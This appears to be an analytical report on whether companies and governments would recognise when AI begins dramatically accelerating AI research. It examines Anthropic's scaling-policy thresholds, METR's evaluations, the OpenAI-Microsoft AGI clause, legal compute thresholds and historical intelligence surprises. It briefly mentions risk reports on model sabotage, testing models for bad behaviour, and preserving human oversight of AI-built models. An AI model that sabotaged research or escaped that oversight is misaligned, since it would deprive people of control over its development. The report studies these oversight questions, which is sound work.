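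On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk echoed the call. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reported that the growing alarm sent stocks falling and that President Trump attacked Amodei personally. These consequences make the warning more credible than the one in June. But a slowdown that binds every company also preserves the leader's advantage. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would let evaluators in whether or not its rivals did, but would do the rest only if the whole industry did. Anthropic's decision in late November to delay training its next model without waiting for rivals is better evidence, because the delay set back only Anthropic.

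The best evidence that the warnings are sincere comes from people who gave something up. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise never to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. Neither was selling an AI model, so it is hard to believe that the whole alarm is a sales campaign, though their sincerity doesn't make their forecasts accurate. Marketing more plausibly explains when companies publish their warnings and which figures they put first.

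Companies also have reasons to understate. High numbers invite regulation, frighten the public and can be used against the company in court after an accident. They can also trigger the company's own safety commitments. In June, Anthropic published an impressive figure, its eightfold increase in code. But the public version of its August risk report left out its estimate of how close it was to doubling its pace, a figure that could create obligations for the company. The two figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

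### What the other companies stood to gain

OpenAI's position was close to Anthropic's. It reported in September that AI was accelerating its research, and its leaders called for caution while the company prepared to sell shares. The agreement between these two rivals is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because both gain from the same claim. A wish to persuade investors could explain it just as well as what the companies had seen.

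By contrast, while governments were considering rules, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI*). That position helps a company that wants no new rules. But in July 2025, when Meta was offering researchers enormous sums to join its new laboratory, Zuckerberg had written that superintelligence was "in sight" and that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI improving itself. Someone could believe both that superintelligence is near and that it will be safe, but Zuckerberg stressed each point at a time when it could help Meta.

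Huang's reassurance is even weaker evidence. Nvidia sells the chips, so a slowdown would hurt it whether or not the danger was real.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, a slower forecast than Amodei's. Google pays for its research largely out of advertising profits, so it has less need than Anthropic or OpenAI to excite new investors. It also has a large existing business that regulators could damage. Both facts would favour a calm tone, but so would an honest belief that AGI is some years off.

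### Are the warnings an attempt to capture regulation?

Critics also accuse the leading companies of wanting rules that will hurt their competitors. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described the general pattern, using laws against selling alcohol on Sundays as an example. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked them because they closed the legal shops. In AI, a rule that requires expensive testing might bankrupt a start-up but barely affect a company worth a trillion dollars.

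David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that September's warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and to growing competition from open-source AI. The point about open-source AI is somewhat persuasive, because Anthropic and OpenAI charge for access to their best models, and a ban on models that anyone can download would remove cheaper competitors.

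That argument is weaker for the laws that companies have supported. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which puts most of the burden on Anthropic and its largest rivals and spares start-ups. A company is more credible when the rules it asks for would mainly bind itself rather than others.

Trump made a different accusation, asking why AI companies wanted regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If he is right about the effect, the rules wouldn't enrich the companies, and they are arguing against their own interests, which is a reason to take them more seriously.

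The accusation that Anthropic warns about AI to win favourable regulation also doesn't show whether AI research is accelerating. A drug company profits from announcing that its drug works, and sometimes the drug does work. People find out by looking at the trial. Similarly, the redactions in METR's report matter more than Anthropic's motives, because they limit what readers can check.

### What Trump said and what his government did

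Governments can gain from denying that AI is close to a dangerous threshold, because admitting it would commit them to expensive and unpopular action. They can also gain from exaggerating how close it is, because they can use a race to justify spending and secrecy. Trump did both in the autumn of 2026, when he described AI as bigger than the industrial revolution and called the fear of it a hoax.

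His administration had been more cautious in early summer. It issued an executive order on AI security on 2 June and a national security memorandum on 6 June. According to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, both promoted faster adoption but included restraints, such as protection against releasing models with undetected flaws. The export controls on Anthropic's models followed within days of the models' launch that month.

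On 14 September, two days after Amodei's call to slow down, Trump published six posts dismissing the danger. He compared it with the investigation into his links with Russia and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu argued that Trump saw the AI boom, with its new data centres, rising stock market and lead over China, as his own. AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) reported that Huang and Sacks were advising him. A president in that position would probably have called the danger a hoax whatever the evidence, so the posts are almost worthless as evidence about AI.

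At the White House on 29 September, Trump promised never to stifle AI and announced that company leaders had signed a voluntary accord with internal and external reviews. Rugaber and colleagues noted that details were not immediately available. Five days later he created a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) listed among its members the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Trump said the task force would keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the government took AI seriously as a security matter, but the task force's stated purpose did not include measuring the pace of AI research.

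On 8 November CBS broadcast an interview in which Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported that he was also open to working with Democrats on safeguards. The recent elections are a simpler explanation for this openness than recognition of a crunch period, although METR had published its report on Anthropic three days before the broadcast. The Republicans had just lost more than 40 House seats and at least seven in the Senate, according to CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview* (2026), and data centres had been a major issue in the campaign.

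Eleven days later Trump addressed foreign leaders in Shenzhen, and reporters disagreed about what he said. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reported the word as "globalist". He had largely withdrawn his remark about guardrails if he said "robust", but may only have been rejecting international rules if he said "globalist", though he went on to oppose anything that would "control and stifle" the technology. Other governments had to choose between these readings to work out the American position.

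That same week, the government made a more expensive commitment, a Commerce Department rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in five other countries. Limits like this cost American companies sales, so they are good evidence that the government considers AI strategically valuable. But China hawks in Congress were also pressing for them, and the rule does not show whether any official thinks AI research has sped up.

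Trump's denials could still affect whether his government recognises a crunch period in time. An analyst who finds that AI research is accelerating has to pass this up to a president who has publicly called the danger a hoax. Some would soften the finding or wait for stronger evidence, so the president might not hear all the bad news his staff know about.

### China and governments without a leading developer

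China's leaders sounded more worried. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control. In April 2025 Xi had told the Communist Party's Politburo that China should build systems to monitor AI, give early warning of its risks and respond to emergencies.

But the country that is behind gains most from a joint slowdown, and a call for human control commits a government to nothing until somebody proposes inspections. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI was the main battleground of global technological competition, and singled out the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model. A security ministry has good reason to stress foreign threats, since they justify a larger role for it. Both men may also be sincere.

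China's conduct also reveals little about whether Beijing is watching for the automation of AI research. Trump was wrong to say that China had no restrictions on AI. Since 2023 China has required companies to register public generative AI services and submit them to security reviews, but those rules mostly concern what the services tell the public. Outsiders know almost nothing about what Xi's advisers tell him in private about automating AI research.

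Officials with no AI industry to protect have less to lose by raising the alarm. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called in September for urgent action against "unprecedented risks". He had no obvious financial motive to exaggerate, but he had no access to the companies' records, so his warning added little to what Amodei had already said.

### How independent are the evaluators?

Scripps News called METR an "independent monitoring group" when it reported the finding about Anthropic. METR took no payment for the assessment, but it could see the records only because Anthropic gave it access. An evaluator may not get access again if it embarrasses a company, and it can please the company without lying by choosing the milder of two reasonable wordings.

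METR criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and Anthropic still gave it deeper access in August. But Anthropic wanted a reputation for openness that year, and a less willing company might not tolerate such criticism.

A separate problem is that two major funders of AI safety work have also invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part in it. Moskovitz is also the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, where Cotra worked before she joined METR. He has since moved his Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle, so he does not stand to gain personally, but the non-profit will still have more to give away if the share price rises.

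It is hard to say which way such money would push an evaluator. METR published its finding two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. News of faster progress might have made the shares more attractive, or less attractive if it brought regulation closer. An evaluator may also have its own reason to find danger, because donors give more to groups working on an urgent problem.

METR's record counts against a strong bias in either direction. In 2025 it reported that AI had slowed experienced programmers down, which helped neither those selling AI nor those raising money to stop it. In 2026 it reported that AI was speeding Anthropic up, which its own team had not expected. Because METR has published both kinds of result, outsiders have a reason to change their minds when it reports a new one.

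The companies still decide what METR gets to assess, and nobody has published anything comparable about Google or Meta. Their silence is hard to interpret because a company might refuse an assessment to avoid regulation if it had sped up a lot, to avoid disappointing investors if it had barely sped up, or to protect its methods in either case.

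## Can contracts, company policies and laws define the moment in advance?

A company finds it harder to deny that its research has sped up if it wrote down beforehand what a speed-up would look like. That is the purpose of a trigger threshold, a condition in a contract, company policy or law that obliges someone to act once it is met. People can debate the condition calmly, and settle who will decide whether it has been met, before anyone knows whom the answer will hurt.

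Banks routinely define such moments in their loan contracts. A contract might let the bank demand repayment if the borrower's debts exceed four times its yearly earnings. Both figures come from accounts that an outside auditor checks, and both sides know what happens if the borrower breaks the limit. Nobody has yet written an AI threshold that combines a numerical limit, independently checked figures and a consequence agreed in advance.

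### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, its licence to use OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it.

Anyone relying on this definition would have recognised the crunch period late, if at all, because AI could take over AI research while still bad at nursing, plumbing and running a shop. The wording was also vague, since "most" work could mean most hours, most wages or most kinds of job. OpenAI stood to gain from a reading that was easier to meet, and Microsoft from a stricter one.

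In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a different definition in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of earning the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but this definition would mainly have detected commercial success. A very popular shopping assistant might have met it without doing any research, while a system that automated research inside OpenAI might have earned nothing for a year.

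In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI could no longer decide the question alone. But the panel would start work only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so it could not have warned anyone if OpenAI chose not to declare it. The agreement also reduced the consequences of a declaration. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI, though OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel had verified the claim.

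They revised the deal again in April 2026, and OpenAI's payments now run until 2030 whatever its technology achieves. A declaration of AGI has lost its main financial consequence. Both companies had good reason to make this change, since it is hard to plan or raise money when a vaguely defined event could wipe out rights worth billions. Other companies would too, so commercial contracts are unlikely to keep a trigger that is vague and expensive.

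### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic's threshold is more relevant to the crunch period because it concerns AI research directly. In September 2023, the company published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy that links its models' abilities to the precautions it takes. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies.

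Anthropic has rewritten the AI research part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times. The table compares the older definitions with those in versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4 (all 2026).

| Version | What would meet the threshold |
|---|---|
| Before February 2026, lower level | A model that could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely |
| Before February 2026, upper level | A model that could cause "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of AI's effective scale |
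| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost; or progress at double the rate expected without much help from AI, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend "could lead" to more acceleration |
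| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI helped much, and more acceleration must seem "likely" |

Version 3.0 removed the lower level, which was the earlier warning. Anthropic had promised that when it reached that level, it would make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable degree. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer promises this, though it recommends something similar to the whole industry.

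Version 3.1 made the threshold easier to check in one way, because a company can measure how fast its models are improving, but nobody can test directly whether a model "could" compress two years into one. But the company then has to compare that pace with what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. The later comparison with a real past rate avoids that problem.

Doubling the rate of progress is also a more demanding condition than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, so together they improve AI ninefold. Fitting two years of progress into one would mean an 81-fold gain, because the second year's gains multiply the first's. If computing power grew no faster than usual, AI would have to speed up researchers far more than twofold, as Cotra argued from METR's figures.

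The comparison with the fastest past rate can raise the threshold further. Suppose Anthropic would have gained 15 points a year on its capability index without AI, but had once sustained 18. It would meet this part of the test at 30 points a year under the April wording, and at 36 under the July wording.

The change makes sense because it guards against the unusually slow baseline that METR considered. But Anthropic tightened the test between April and July 2026, just as its estimate of the speed-up was rising towards 2. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company had rewritten two of its thresholds since its previous risk report. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has corrected a bad definition or moved a threshold it was about to cross, and the company might not be sure either.

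### From "not yet" to "met" in nine months

In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached the next AI research threshold. To comply with its policy, it prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Later that month, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold.

The next risk report came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private estimate was just below 2. METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the line, which METR called an early-warning threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking it had not.

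So the people with the best data thought that Anthropic had possibly, but probably not, crossed its threshold. More data might not have settled it. METR's main estimate for the period up to October was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Depending on how the errors are distributed, the chance that the true figure was 2 or more is between one in three and one in two, before counting any doubts about the index itself. Anthropic's policy specifies the factor of 2 but not how sure the company has to be. On this evidence, a company that acts only when it can show that the figure is above 2 would do nothing, while one that acts unless it can show that the figure is below 2 would have to act at once.

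Anthropic then had to describe the same uncertainty to investors. Zinner compared three versions of its prospectus:

- **26 October:** Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
- **2 November:** It added that it had failed to identify one in time in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, but had not designated any current model as exceeding it.
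- **10 November:** It announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The addition on 2 November matters for whether anyone would recognise the crunch period, because Anthropic noticed an acceleration only afterwards, even though it had full access to its own data, a written definition and staff whose job was to apply it.

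METR published its assessment on 5 November. The next day, Cotra wrote that, on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model had met the threshold, but that it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both of Anthropic's statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading.

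Anthropic was probably right to let itself decide based on expectations. A score shows faster progress only after researchers have built a better model, so a company that waits for the scores will always be late. However, forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Zinner notes that METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models, and that the prospectus doesn't identify those models or give the acceleration expected from them. Letting a company treat a threshold as met because it expects to meet it also gives the company a lot of freedom over when to announce it.

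The first known declaration by a frontier developer that AI was dramatically accelerating its research was easy to miss. Anthropic made it by changing one paragraph in the second amendment to a share prospectus, and Zinner found nothing about it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Bankers and lawyers had reason to read the amendment closely, but it did little to create the common knowledge that Cotra wants.

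### What happened when Anthropic met it

Under the policy, Anthropic plans to respond to the declaration by funding ambitious security research, keeping records of all critical AI development, using AI to search those records for threats, and systematically testing its models for bad behaviour. It also plans to report on this work and have at least one outside expert review the reports. These measures would help people notice a problem, but none of them requires Anthropic to slow down.

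Some of the work was already under way regardless of the threshold. Anthropic planned to get better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its target date was January 2027, whether or not it had met the threshold by then. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company achieved this on 6 October, five weeks before it declared the threshold met.

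The policy lists the tougher measures in a separate column. They include security strong enough to stop hackers backed by a powerful state, and a strong argument that nobody has trained dangerous goals into the models, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic recommends these measures to the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

Under earlier, stricter versions of its policy, Anthropic would pause if it reached a threshold without the required safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described this as a binary trigger, which the company replaced in February with more flexible responses. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had decided not to release a powerful internal model but was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic went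 further than its policy required when it delayed training its next model at the end of November.

According to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the 2 November amendment, Anthropic also told investors that it had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models without meaningful human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It was considering changes to its policy to preserve human control. A commitment to preserve that control would be more useful than a better definition of acceleration, but Anthropic was still only considering it.

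### What OpenAI and Google would count

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's policy, sets two levels for AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer would. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it allows OpenAI to make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

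Using the High level would detect a change early, but the level is hard to apply. OpenAI's agents already run for more hours than its researchers work, though they still often need help with longer tasks. OpenAI decides whether agents with this mix of abilities are equivalent to a very good engineer.

The Critical level has a clear number and the harshest consequence in any of these policies, since OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. But a fifth of the time means progress at five times the old rate, and METR's estimate of about 2 for Anthropic would fall far short of that. The second test requires the faster progress to last several months, and four months at that rate would contain as much progress as 20 months used to. OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

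The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for AI research. One is for a model that has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates, and the other is for a model that could do all the work of any team at Google that tries to improve AI, at about the same cost. Google gives no figure for "substantially", so a speedup of 1.5, 2 or 3 times could count. It plans to run tests that flag when a model is approaching a dangerous level, which could give some warning if the tests keep up with the models.

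If all three companies were progressing twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, Anthropic would probably have met its threshold, OpenAI would be well below its highest level, and Google could argue either way. A government that waited for all three to agree would learn little about when AI research had sped up, because the companies define their thresholds differently.

### Why legal thresholds measure something else

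Lawmakers have mostly chosen figures that are easy to check. Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶, alongside its $500 million revenue test.

Like the terms of the bank's loan contract, these thresholds are easy to measure. A company can estimate the number of calculations before training starts, and its revenue is in its accounts. The thresholds are a sensible way to decide which companies a regulator should watch, but they were not meant to detect the automation of AI research and would detect it badly.

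Developers keep finding more efficient training methods, which weakens these thresholds. If methods became three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, the training needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 27 in three years. Matching a model that took 10²⁶ calculations to train would then take only about 4 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold. The leading companies would still be covered because they keep training larger models, but a smaller company might build a capable AI researcher without crossing either threshold.

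A more serious problem is that training thresholds don't count computing power used after training. A company might train one model and then run 100,000 copies of it as researchers. Running the copies would use a great deal of computing power and could start the crunch period, but none of that computing power would count as training. The leading developers also crossed these thresholds some time ago, so crossing them again with each new model doesn't show when research has accelerated.

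Revenue is even less closely related to research ability. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. A company like that could automate its research without any revenue, and SB 53 would not require it to send California the summaries of internal risk that large developers must send.

Both laws allow for some correction. The European Commission can treat a model below the threshold as risky on other grounds, such as its abilities, and a California agency must recommend updates to the state's definitions each year from 2027. But officials need to know about a model's abilities before they can use these powers.

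### The case for flexible policies

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that companies do not need the stricter thresholds with automatic consequences that these examples might suggest. He helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's. He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he is hardly neutral, but his argument does not depend on trusting him.

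Karnofsky thinks that a rigid commitment helps only if the people writing it predict the future well. If they guess wrong, it makes the right action harder. Staff may spend their time meeting the letter of a rule that does little for safety, which may turn their colleagues against safety work in general. He would rather get the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". He also says that the core goals were to embarrass companies into preparing in time, to try out measures that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks, and that getting one company to pause alone was never among them.

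In Karnofsky's example of a commitment that worked, the policy pushed Anthropic to make its models much harder to misuse for biological and chemical weapons, which required many teams with other priorities to cooperate. But the next level would have required protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach that level within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such protection ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or accepting restrictions that would have much the same effect.

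He thinks the old policy did harm here, because if a declaration would force a company to do something close to impossible, the people assessing its models are under pressure to find that the models have not crossed the line. Williams and Freund also describe this incentive. A severe consequence can therefore make a threshold less useful for recognising the crunch period when the company that would suffer it also decides whether the threshold has been crossed.

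Karnofsky also doubts there is a single line to cross. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low, but nobody can show convincingly that it is high. Anthropic added protections against biological misuse in May 2025 because it could not rule out the danger. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high. If a company paused alone in such a zone, he expects most people would think it was raising a false alarm.

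One objection to a flexible policy is that it leaves the most room for excuses when the most money is at stake. Williams and Freund worry that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their policies too. They add that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and mostly decides what to redact. The promise was also less firm than Anthropic had let people believe, because a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones.

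They still came to see the new policy more favourably, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They preferred that the company state honestly what it would do, rather than make a promise it would later break or explain away. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally.

The strongest part of Karnofsky's case for flexible policies is that they make it easier for companies to be honest. Anthropic declared its threshold met in November 2026 under a policy that required fairly little in response, and it might have resisted longer if the declaration had meant a pause. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares and could have faced lawsuits for hiding what it knew, so securities law may explain its honesty better than the policy's flexibility does.

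## How well have past technological and strategic surprises been recognised?

Anthropic told investors that it had once failed to spot an acceleration in time, even though it had all the data. Governments have made similar mistakes about wars, weapons and epidemics. For these cases, historians can often work out who knew what, when leaders accepted it and how long they then took to act.

### Warnings lost in noise

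American code-breakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year before Japan attacked the US fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. The Navy had sent its commander there a war warning ten days earlier. The attack still caught the fleet at anchor and killed about 2,400 Americans.

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter explained the intelligence failure at Pearl Harbor in a 1962 book. According to the publisher's summary, Stanford University Press' *Pearl Harbor*, several government agencies held different parts of the evidence. Bureaucracy delayed some of it, security rules kept some from people who needed it, and nobody at the centre put it together. Much of the evidence also pointed elsewhere, and Wohlstetter called this misleading material "noise". According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, analysts had reports that Japan might attack Siberia,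 the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and earlier false alarms had made them less alert. Some of the noise was correct, since Japan attacked the Philippines hours after Pearl Harbor.

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in the book's foreword that the danger lay in "a poverty of expectations", because planners watch for familiar threats rather than likely ones. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes him as adding that governments miss things everyone assumes somebody else is handling. He also thought people cannot rise to an occasion until they are sure it is the occasion, "which is usually too late".

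### An assumption that explained everything away

Israel had much better intelligence before Egypt and Syria attacked it on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Its military intelligence branch had received numerous warnings and could see unprecedented forces massing on both fronts. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry, blamed the surprise largely on "the conception", a fixed belief that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Analysts therefore took the Syrian build-up for defence and the Egyptian one for an exercise. If they expected an exercise to look just like preparations for war, watching the preparations could not have shown them their mistake.

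Before the 1973 Yom Kippur War, five of the six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria in Israel's military intelligence branch thought war was likely or certain, but political leaders saw only the official estimate that the probability was low. No other body in Israel evaluated intelligence, so the leaders got no second opinion. Junior officers had little reason to object. *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* (Keinon) reports that one officer was reprimanded for predicting a Syrian attack. People who already feel certain also have little reason to look for more evidence. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), the head of the branch, Eli Zeira, chose not to switch on "special means" of collecting intelligence that might have settled the question.

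At 3:50 a.m. on the day the Yom Kippur War began, Prime Minister Golda Meir learned that a highly placed Egyptian source had told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would start that day. Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973* describes how this message raised the estimated likelihood of war from "low probability" to near certainty. Meir ordered a full call-up of the reserves that morning. The army expected the attack at 6 p.m., but it came at 2 p.m., which cut the time for preparation from about 14 hours to 10.

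Zeira had promised the army that he could always give enough warning for an orderly call-up of the reserves. The Agranat Commission found no grounds for this promise, but the army had relied on it so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts without the reserves. A plan for the crunch period that depends on timely warning carries the same risk, unless it also covers what to do if the warning comes late.

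An earlier false alarm had made things worse. In May 1973 the head of the Mossad warned of an Egyptian attack and Israel called up some of its reserves, but no attack came. Defense News' *40 Years Later, Conflicted Accounts of Yom Kippur War* reported that he later regretted the warning because it had helped his detractors. The army's chief of staff, David Elazar, had also thought war likely in May. Richard Betts records in a note to *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that Elazar lost credibility and could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers in October.

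*Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, questions how much the commission blamed the conception and points out that planners can't work without assumptions. That is true, but planners can still decide in advance what evidence would overturn an assumption.

### Detecting what nobody had predicted

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, when American intelligence thought mid-1953 was the most probable date. The United States detected the test within five days, after a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on special filters, according to declassified documents collected in Burr (2009). President Truman received a first report (published by Foreign Policy) on 9 September and announced the test on 23 September. On 20 September, a CIA office was still giving mid-1953 as the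 most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

The military had started building the detection system in 1947, although analysts thought a test was years away. It wasn't running routinely until the spring of 1949. The first 111 alerts all had natural causes such as earthquakes, so on that record alone, alert 112 had about a 1% chance of being real. But the government could easily check it. More planes collected air samples, two laboratories analysed the dust, the British flew their own missions, and the Navy found traces in rainwater. These checks provided several fairly independent kinds of evidence, which together made the government nearly certain in less than three weeks that the alert was real.

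A large response took longer. NSC 68, an official report from April 1950, called for massive military spending, but Truman did not approve it until September, after the Korean War had begun.

In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, forecasters were again wrong, and again found out from physical evidence. In August the CIA's director, John McCone, suspected that the Soviet Union would put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because he thought the new anti-aircraft missiles there must be protecting something. His analysts disagreed, and the official estimate on 19 September was that this was unlikely, partly because the Soviet Union had never based nuclear missiles abroad. Meanwhile, officials had largely kept spy planes away from the island's interior for fear of losing one.

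On 14 October a plane photographed the missile sites. President Kennedy saw the evidence on 16 October and announced a naval blockade six days later. Wohlstetter later compared the intelligence in the two crises in *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, a RAND study. The photographs were much harder to explain away than the scattered reports of 1941. But the United States still thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba when there were around 40,000, and it did not know that they had short-range nuclear weapons ready to use.

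### The same data, weeks apart

In early 2020, governments had much the same information about COVID-19 but responded at very different speeds. On 31 December 2019, China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January. Officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus spread between people, and Wuhan went into lockdown three days later. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January.

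Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December. On 27 January, when South Korea had four known cases, its officials met manufacturers to discuss tests. They approved the first test eight days later. Italy announced a national lockdown on 9 March, and Britain on 23 March. In 2025, Britain's public inquiry used modelling to estimate that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave.

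Recent experience probably explains much of the difference. Taiwan had lived through SARS in 2003, and South Korea had changed its rules after MERS in 2015 so it could approve tests quickly. Britain's main pandemic plan was for influenza. British officials delayed in March while they disagreed about how bad the epidemic would get and whether the public would tolerate strict measures. Missing data is a poor explanation for the delay, because they could see what was happening in Italy.

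Delay was harmful because the epidemic grew exponentially. If infections double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them about fivefold (2^(7/3) ≈ 5). Hospital admissions also lag infections by a week or more, so a government that waits for hospitals to fill responds after the epidemic has grown much larger.

### From a 10% chance to a bomb project

In January 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard learned that scientists in Berlin had split the uranium atom. He realised that each split might release neutrons that would split more atoms, causing a chain reaction that could power a bomb. Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he asked another physicist, Isidor Rabi, to persuade Enrico Fermi to keep the idea secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" and explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if people may die of it.

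Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. So they could agree on a probability of 10% and still disagree about what to do.

The experiment to look for the neutrons cost little. Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented some radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and his colleague Walter Zinn detected them in an afternoon. He expected money for further work to be easy to get. In August Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, who received it in October and set up a committee. At its first meeting, the Army's representative told the physicists that troops' morale, not weapons, won wars. The committee promised $6,000, which arrived in 1940. Between the end of June 1939 and the following spring, nobody in the United States ran an experiment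 on a chain reaction in natural uranium.

Fear of embarrassment also slowed the work. In June 1940 the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, dissolved a group of expert advisers on the day it met. He worried that Congress might investigate if the project failed after the government had spent half a million dollars on the advice of recent immigrants. According to Szilard, this stopped uranium work for six months.

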